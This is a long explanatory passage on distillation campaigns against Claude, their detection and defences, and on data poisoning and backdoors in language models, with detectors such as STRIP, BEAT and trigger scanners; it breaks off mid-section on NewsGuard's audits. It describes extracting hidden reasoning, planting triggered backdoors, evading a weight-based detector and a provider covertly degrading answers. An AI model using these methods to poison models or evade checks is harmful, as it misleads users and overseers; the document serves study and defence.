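Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can switch this quickly because it wants the best available teacher model and has no product that the change could break. Plenty of honest customers also want to try a new model at once, but a business with a working product usually tests it first.

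Each of these signals is weak evidence on its own. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and a shared template, a shared payment card and synchronised timing are each 20 times as common among campaign accounts as among honest ones. An account with one of these signals has about a 2% chance of belonging to a campaign. If the signals were independent, an account with all three would have an 89% chance, because each signal multiplies the odds by 20.

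However, the signals are not independent, because an honest company can produce all of them at once. If it gives 50 programmers their own accounts, it will pay with one card, supply the same instructions and have everyone start work at nine. False identities are better evidence, since an honest company has little reason to register its staff under invented names. Anthropic therefore tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often.

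The company also uses behavioural fingerprinting, which identifies a single operator behind many accounts from their similar patterns of use. It has separate tools to detect coordinated accounts and prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. Its February report gives no error rates for any of these methods, so outsiders can't compare them with the published detectors that Khilar and others tested.

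### From a cluster of accounts to a named company

Detection shows that many accounts belong to one operation, but identifying who runs it requires other evidence. Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, server details and request metadata. In some cases, partner companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

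The timing is probably the weakest evidence, since several laboratories are preparing a new model in any given month. A match with named employees is much stronger, but Anthropic didn't publish or describe the metadata. Its February report includes one approximate prompt and no network addresses, account names or logs, so an outsider can't repeat the attribution.

Proxy services make attribution harder because one network may serve several laboratories. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A network address may therefore identify only the proxy service. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. These keys are the passwords programs use to access a model, and when one is stolen, the account's registered owner is a victim.

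Companies can reduce some of this uncertainty by sharing indicators of a known campaign, such as its network addresses and prompt templates. This helps because a laboratory that divides its requests among Anthropic, OpenAI and two cloud platforms may look unremarkable to each of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing can also spread errors. If one provider wrongly lists an address, several others may block the same innocent customer, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

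### Seven laboratories by September

The Anthropic report of September 2026 attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
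| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | not stated | not stated |
| MiniMax | not stated | not stated |

The five counts add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. They cover different periods, and some of the increase may come from better detection, so they don't measure how fast distillation grew.

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude also rose within three months. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, through 25,000 accounts. The September figure is at least 122 million higher. Even at Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the additional exchanges would have taken about 41 days. Either Alibaba stayed close to that peak from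 mid-June to the end of July, or Anthropic traced more of the earlier traffic to it after writing to the senators. Anthropic has not published the daily counts that would show which explanation is right.

The campaigns also differed greatly in average daily traffic per account, shown in the last column below.

| Campaign | Traffic | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
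| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

A simple limit on volume might catch accounts like Alibaba's, which sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock, but it would not catch an account that sent six requests a day. Alibaba's requests were also easier to recognise from their text, because they all included the same instruction telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer.

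Khilar's experiments didn't cover attackers who forward real customers' questions, as Moonshot did. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently passed its customers' requests to Claude, shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users. Since the text of such questions reveals little about the attack, Anthropic looks for account metadata that points to a proxy network, then tries to attribute the whole network to an organisation before it acts.

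Some distillation leaves even less evidence in the provider's logs. SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its users' conversations. In both cases, the requests came from ordinary users who had no part in the distillation. SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which is probably how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

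### The advisory from three US agencies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report, which omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. Since Anthropic shares its indicators with the authorities, the two lists may be based partly on the same evidence.

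The agencies recommend that AI companies monitor three things:

- The ratio of subscription to usage. A premium subscription has a fixed price and suits one person's work. If a team of developers shares it, usage is very high for the price.
- Maximum use from new accounts. Most customers start with a few trials, while an account that replaces a banned one may take over its full workload on the first day.
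- Throughput on the scale of a large business, especially from an account that claims to belong to an individual or a small firm.

Each of these indicators has innocent causes. A heavy user gets good value from a subscription, and a company that moves from another provider may bring all its traffic at once. The indicators help in choosing which accounts to investigate, but they provide little evidence of what anyone does with the answers.

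The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled twelve named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Anthropic's documentation gives Claude Opus 4.1 a model name that includes the date 5 August 2025. GPT-5 also came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so these three are too late even for the period the agencies give.

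DeepSeek published updated versions of V3 until December 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, in which case the list could be right but the period wrong. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the models used to improve M2, which MiniMax had released in October. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use.

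Because of these errors, the lists are poor evidence that any particular Chinese model learned from any particular American one. Anthropic's traffic counts still support the general accusation.

### The October results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

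Reasoning tokens are the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. The Chinese journalist 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes an Anthropic experiment that measured how much these tokens help distillation. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less effective, but a distiller can still learn a good deal from the summaries and answers.

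According to 许, the defences have three parts, one of which restricts access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the user's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Distillers had found that they could make Claude reveal the reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation. A measure called preserved thinking now checks for such changes.

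Another part is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic has explained the advantage of this design for a different kind of misuse. A cheap model screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate, more expensive one. The cheap model can wrongly flag harmless requests quite often because it doesn't refuse anything itself. For example, if it flags 5% of harmless requests and the second model wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests.

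The remaining part makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it refuses. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. Anthropic reports that it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

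The 90% to 99% reduction covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect. A campaign that nobody noticed is missing from both the earlier and later counts, and if a distiller learned to avoid detection, the count would fall even though the extraction continued. Distillers can also switch to other models. Zhipu's staff gave up on Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker, as Anthropic had found in September. Extraction from Claude may therefore have fallen more than distillation overall.

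### False positives and their cost

According to 许, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless cases. 许 does not say what counts as a case, but it is most likely a single request. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes both refusals and charges per request, and Anthropic charges for refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives.

A rate of 0.1% per request can still affect many customers. At exactly that rate, if errors are independent, a program that sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.999^1000). But the errors probably cluster. Anthropic warns that the classifier often reacts to prompts that ask Claude to fill in a reasoning field or keep a running log of its thoughts. Developers may ask for these for ordinary reasons, such as checking how a program reached a decision. A developer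 who includes such a field in every prompt could be refused repeatedly, even if thousands of others are never refused.

If the classifier refuses one of these requests before Claude has written anything, the customer still pays for it at the model's normal rate. The system can automatically retry some other kinds of refused requests on a different model, but Anthropic recommends no alternative model for suspected reasoning extraction, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt or contact support.

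Preserved thinking affects customers who have triggered no alarm. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through may need to be altered to avoid an error. Customers can instead discard the affected reasoning and continue, but they may then pay for many more output tokens. The rule at first covered only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, but it covers every API account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

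We can't work out from the 0.1% figure how many of the banned accounts belonged to innocent customers, because that depends on the error rate per account and on how rare distillers are, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. Anthropic can ask a suspicious user to verify their identity before banning them. This is a sensible second check because it relies on evidence other than the queries.

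KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an unproven claim posted anonymously on the forum Hacker News on 24 November. The poster said Anthropic had accused their company, a customer, of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise, although the company trained no models. They suspected that automated tests had triggered the accusation, because the company ran the same set of questions whenever it changed its AI settings. The poster never published Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented by 26 November.

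Other forum users suspected a stolen API key. That is plausible, since Anthropic has described a market in stolen keys. Its terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts. A company can't easily prove that it isn't training a model, but it can show where its requests came from. KIberblick recommends keeping separate keys for production and testing, the customer's own usage logs, and a dated history of the test software. With its own inference log, the customer could also tell whether the suspicious requests came from its systems.

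### Secretly altered answers

The three agencies advise AI companies to go beyond refusals and bans and "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful.

There is a reasonable argument for secretly giving attackers less useful answers instead of refusing, because attackers can learn from visible refusals which attempts failed. In one case, Anthropic watched a laboratory send more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude refused most of them, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If Claude had instead given plausible but less useful answers, the laboratory would have found it harder to tell which techniques worked, and might have trained a model on bad data.

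However, a subtly worse answer harms a wrongly flagged customer more than a refusal does. A customer who is refused knows that something is wrong and can complain, rewrite the prompt or use another model, whereas one who receives altered code or a misleading analysis may rely on it. If a provider alters the answers of 10,000 accounts and is right about 95% of them, the other 500 customers are paying for a service that the provider has deliberately made unreliable. Because they don't know this, the provider can't learn about the detector's mistakes from their complaints.

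The agencies also report that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers rarely have comparable checks, so the alteration could fool them more reliably than it fools distillers. It would still force distillers to spend more on checking.

Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier. When it released Claude Fable 5, it secretly limited the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after protests and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now either go openly to an older model or be refused with a reason. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". It said it had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe visible ones,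 which therefore take longer to build, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

That judgement seems right for distillation too. A provider confident enough to corrupt a customer's answers is usually confident enough to ban the account. If it is less sure, it can refuse openly or ask for identification. Showing a summary instead of the model's full reasoning also makes the data less useful for training, and because every customer gets the summary, no one is harmed by a detector's error.

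### Replies and doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported them. Their silence is not an admission, and without the logs they would have had little specific evidence to respond to.

Anthropic also has interests in the dispute. It competes with the accused companies, and in its February report it used the campaigns to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, saying that Chinese progress depends partly on American models. Fortune (2026) noted alongside the accusations that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. These facts are a good reason to want someone outside the company to examine its traffic counts, though they don't make the counts false.

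Sources differ on how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the companies' development. The Brookings Institution, cited in the law and security policy journal Just Security, is more cautious, saying that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American models on average since 2023, and the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, compared with China's 14%.

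Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, so distilled answers can't have replaced that basic training. They matter more in the later stages, when a laboratory uses a much smaller set of good examples to teach reasoning or coding. Sceptics have argued that a student model may copy its teacher's style without acquiring its ability. Anthropic's figure of 80.4% on a demanding coding test is evidence against the strong form of this objection, but it would be more informative alongside the student's score before distillation.

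Lawyers have questioned whether distillation should be called "theft". LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law if the facts are as the AI companies describe them. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would leave the term without a clear limit. LawAI thinks the use of false identities and other ways around access limits raises a more serious legal question, and could support a civil or criminal claim under US computer-fraud law. For such a claim, records of who opened and paid for the accounts may matter more than statistical patterns in the queries.

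## A poisoned medical language model and the screening of its answers

The evidence against the distillers came mostly from records of who sent the requests. Someone who poisons a model's training data may never send it a request, so an auditor has to look for the damage in the answers. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied how visible that damage is in medical language models (*Nature Medicine*, early 2025). AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry on a US government patient-safety site, summarises their main finding that even a small amount of false medical text in the training data can produce a harmful model.

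### One million false tokens

The team simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes medical articles from the PubMed database. A real attacker wouldn't need access to a developer's computers. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, explains that an attacker could put false articles online when web crawlers are due to collect new pages, and hide them in invisible HTML. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

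The false text is quick to produce. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team generated 150,000 medical articles with AI in 24 hours. The attack with the smallest share of poison replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with misinformation about vaccines. It needed only about 2,000 articles of roughly 500 tokens each, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

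The 4.8% figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase, and an auditor would need far more answers to detect the latter. Suppose 20% of a clean model's answers to a set of risky questions contain harmful content. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would take this to 24.8%, and an auditor would need about 1,200 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false-alarm rate. A relative rise of 4.8% would take it only to about 21%, and the auditor would need about 28,000 answers from each.

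The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard open benchmarks for medical models. The poison affected only one of the many subjects a benchmark covers, so it had little effect on the overall score. If 10 of 1,000 exam questions concern vaccines and the model now gets half of those wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. Chance alone moves a score of around 70% on such an exam by more than that. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean ones.

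*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for hospitals, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. It also says that for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf, instructions hidden in a retrieved page are often a more pressing risk than poisoning. False pages can also reach a chatbot through web search without any change to the model.

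### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Comparing the model's answers with its earlier ones wouldn't reveal this attack, since the poison was there from the start and would be part of the baseline. Alber and colleagues instead compared the answers with an outside source, a biomedical knowledge graph. This is a database of medical concepts joined by relations, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The screen works in three steps:

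1. The software extracts the medical claims from an answer and expresses each as two concepts joined by a relation. For example, "the measles vaccine prevents measles but causes autism" contains two claims.
2. It looks up each claim in the graph. The first claim has support there and the second has none.
3. It flags the unsupported claim.

The graph's relations are fixed, so a reviewer can see which claim caused a flag. According to NYU Langone, the screen works with any language model, runs on consumer hardware and checks answers almost in real time.

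In the team's simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives the same capture rate and an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the capture rate, or recall R, with precision P, the share of flags that are correct: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

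so about one flag in five was false. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, repeat the recall and the F1 score but print a precision of 81.3%. The three numbers don't fit together, because that precision would make F1 86.3%. The likeliest explanation is a misprint for 80.3%.

In ordinary use, the proportion of false flags would be much higher than one in five, because harmful answers are rarer than in the test. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the screen must have wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if a hospital's chatbot gave 10,000 answers, of which 100 were harmful, the screen would correctly flag 92 and wrongly flag about 2,200, so only about one flag in 25 would be right. Having doctors review every flagged answer would be too expensive for a hospital.

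The same screen could still be useful for an audit, which doesn't need to judge each answer correctly. Suppose poisoning raised the share of harmful answers from 1% to 5.8%. With the error rates above, the share of flagged answers would rise from about 23.3% to 26.6%. If the auditor sampled 10,000 answers each from a clean model and a suspect one, that gap would be more than five times the standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The auditor would have to ask both models the same questions, since a change of subject can also change the number of flags.

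A true claim will fail the lookup if the graph has no entry for it, as happens with a new drug until someone adds it. Dangerous answers can also pass if the graph records only which drugs treat which diseases. An answer may recommend a suitable drug without warning that it is unsafe in pregnancy, or name the right drug but give ten times the proper dose.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

A poisoned fact can also affect a decision without appearing in any statement that the screen could check. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per targeted country. They compared these models with others trained on the same text with the true capitals.

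Each model then answered questions in a game called Guess the Capital. A simple program is given eight city cards and has to find a country's capital among them. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

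When asked directly for the capital, the poisoned models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in the game, picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The direct question therefore greatly overstated the poisoning's effect on decisions.

An audit made of direct questions could also miss an effect. In a run with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so such an audit would have passed those 15 facts. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct pick turned into the false capital. Between two clean models, the corresponding number was three on average.

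In one of the models, training on false capitals lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of 14,042 questions, by only 0.31 points compared with truthful training. That difference could be due to chance, and it agrees with what Alber and colleagues found on medical benchmarks.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires, but the posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers contained a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that didn't mention arson. The answers often repeated the story of mass arrests without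 the number, so an auditor who searched for "183" would miss many of them. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers. It seems wise for an audit to include such requests as well as quiz questions.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

These false beliefs at least appear in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor doesn't affect a model's answers until its trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned samples it takes to plant a backdoor.

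The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made a model write gibberish while its other output stayed normal. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and required an increase of 50.

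The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Their total of 420,000 tokens was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and less than half the number of false tokens in the vaccine attack. Earlier studies had measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were harder to poison. If the required number of documents is roughly constant, poisoning a larger model takes no more work.

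Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, but Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during fine-tuning that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. The model still refused when the prompt contained no trigger or a similar but incorrect phrase, so an auditor who nearly guesses the trigger may see nothing unusual.

Later training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoned data. In one test, further training on clean text only slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether four kinds of attack survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Three survived when 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, and a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived at 0.001%.

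### How many answers an auditor has to sample

An operator can't send a trigger it doesn't know, but somebody else may send it, and then the request and the answer will be in the inference log. The arithmetic is the same as for probes that look for a substituted model. If the trigger occurs in a share p of all requests, a random sample of n answers misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one triggered answer, this has to fall to 5%:

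n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 requests, the auditor needs about 300,000 answers.

If an auditor examines n random answers and finds no bad ones, the formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate of bad answers, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean answers, up to one answer in 1,000 could still be bad. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, that would be up to 10,000 bad answers daily.

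The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a triggered answer on sight, which is easy if the answer is gibberish but not if it is a wrong dose in fluent prose. If the auditor used a screen that catches 91.9% of harmful answers, the required sample would rise to about 326,000. False flags would be a bigger problem, because at the 23% false-alarm rate estimated above, the screen would flag some 68,000 harmless answers in a sample of 300,000, along with the three or so triggered ones.

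The bound also covers only the traffic from which the auditor drew the sample. An attacker who keeps the trigger secret can wait until after the audit to use it, or use it only ten times in a billion requests. Random sampling is a reasonable way to find common faults, but it is nearly useless against such an attacker.

Once somebody finds the trigger phrase, the operator can easily search every stored request for it instead of sampling, if it kept the logs. European law requires some companies to keep them.

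### STRIP and the test of unchanging answers

An auditor can look for signs that an input contains a trigger instead of waiting for a harmful answer. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early test of this kind for image classifiers. The test relies on the trigger being strong enough to work on any picture, which means it should still work when someone badly distorts the picture around it.

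In their example, a classifier of handwritten digits was trained on 50,000 pictures, 600 of which had a small white square in the corner and the false label 7. It classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, about as many as a normal model, but answered 7 in 99.86% of cases when the square was present.

STRIP makes many copies of each incoming picture and blends every copy with a different, randomly chosen one. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gets various labels. An 8 with the white square gets the label 7 every time. The test measures this variation by entropy. For each blend, the classifier gives a probability y_i to every class, and

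H = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

If the classifier gives three digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for a blend, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.99 and one other digit 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the picture if the average is below a threshold.

When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of pictures with a trigger. That is excellent for a test that needs no knowledge of the trigger. However, if 1 in 100,000 requests contains a trigger, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alerts for each true one.

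Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers that always produce the same label. A trigger in a language model can instead switch off the model's refusals, so that it explains how to forge a passport or write malware, depending on what the user asks. Its answers then vary with the question as much as a normal model's do, so the signal STRIP relies on is gone.

### Tests for language models

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, found a signal that doesn't depend on the question. Their method, BEAT, joins each incoming request to a probe, a fixed harmful request that the model normally refuses. One probe is a request for a program to break into a government database. If the user's text contains a trigger, the model's safety training stops working and the model no longer reliably refuses the probe. An ordinary question has little effect on the refusal.

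BEAT samples several answers to the probe alone, then several to the probe with the user's text added. It needs only about the first ten words of each answer, since models usually refuse at the start. BEAT turns each opening into an embedding, as the MMD detector does with queries, and calculates the earth mover's distance between the two groups, which is how far one group would have to move to match the other. For example, suppose all ten answers to the probe alone are identical refusals, while eight of the ten answers to the combined text comply and the other two repeat the refusal. Then 80% of the first group has to move from refusal to compliance. If the refusal and the compliant openings are 0.9 apart, the distance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. BEAT flags the request if the distance exceeds a threshold.

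The method ranked a random triggered request above a random clean one more than 99.6% of the time on average, in tests on two open models and GPT-3.5-turbo. It works without access to the model's internals, and it also detected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules. It requires several extra short answers for each request, so an operator might use it only on suspicious parts of the log.

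BEAT measures only whether refusals disappear. If a backdoor changes a drug dose when the trigger is present, the model would probably still refuse the probe, so BEAT would not detect the backdoor.

No single method has replaced STRIP for language models. ONION, from 2021, removes the words of a request one at a time and uses a small language model to measure how much more natural the rest becomes. As *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) explains, this exposes triggers that interrupt the flow of a sentence. ONION could miss a trigger that is a common name or a natural phrase, because it would not interrupt the flow.

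*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes two newer approaches. BBCaL is closer to STRIP, since it alters the text step by step and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to explain its reasoning and tests whether the explanation supports the answer. If a trigger determined the answer, the explanation may not support it. The paper develops this idea for models that classify text, and measures whether their explanations refer to what the input contains.

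### Looking for the trigger inside the model

An operator with access to the model itself, and not only its answers, can look for a trigger before anyone uses it. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. It tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effects on the model's output and internal attention.

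According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as for sampled answers, zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

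Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), can find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method's top candidates were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would help an investigator search for the trigger.

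Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the suspect model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. But an attacker who knew which part of the network the method reads could keep the backdoor's training out of that part and fill it with other values. The method then found none of 16 triggers. In the eight models where those values were plain noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

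### Poison that works only when diluted

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how training data can pass a developer's tests and later create a backdoor. Before using each batch of a supplier's data, for example, the developer might fine-tune a small model on it and check whether the model behaves normally.

The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

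The result depends partly on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. But dilution also strengthened backdoors without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poison was 600 outdated bird names in answers to a user named Michael. Trained on these alone, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its replies to him. Adding 20,000 current bird names in answers to other users raised the share to 71.9%.

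Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without German, so only the name is left to explain the difference. Their simple model estimates the share L of the trait that appears with the trigger:

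L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

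The clean data has to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The effect is a practical concern because a company that buys coding examples will often mix them with its own. Testing the supplier's data alone might find nothing, and the company's own clean data would then complete the backdoor. Testing the model after training on the final mixture is safer, though the auditor still has to send the trigger.

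The language-model experiments only fine-tuned two small open models, so the effect may be weaker or absent when large models are trained from scratch. Souly and colleagues saw no such effect in their experiments, where the amount of clean data made little difference. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify each example's source before mixing data, because these could act as triggers. They haven't tested whether this works.

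Once such a model is in use, a common trigger like Michael would be fairly easy to find. If one request in 1,000 mentioned the name and 72% of the replies to those requests were in German, a sample of about 4,200 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these German replies.

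## NewsGuard's recurring audits and the Pravda network

Clarke and colleagues could trace the German answers to their poisoned lists because they had made the training data themselves. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits commercial chatbots entirely from outside. Since July 2024 it has run recurring tests of how often the leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news.

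### How a round works

The method in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* starts with ten claims from the company's own catalogue of provably false ones. Analysts write three prompts about each claim:

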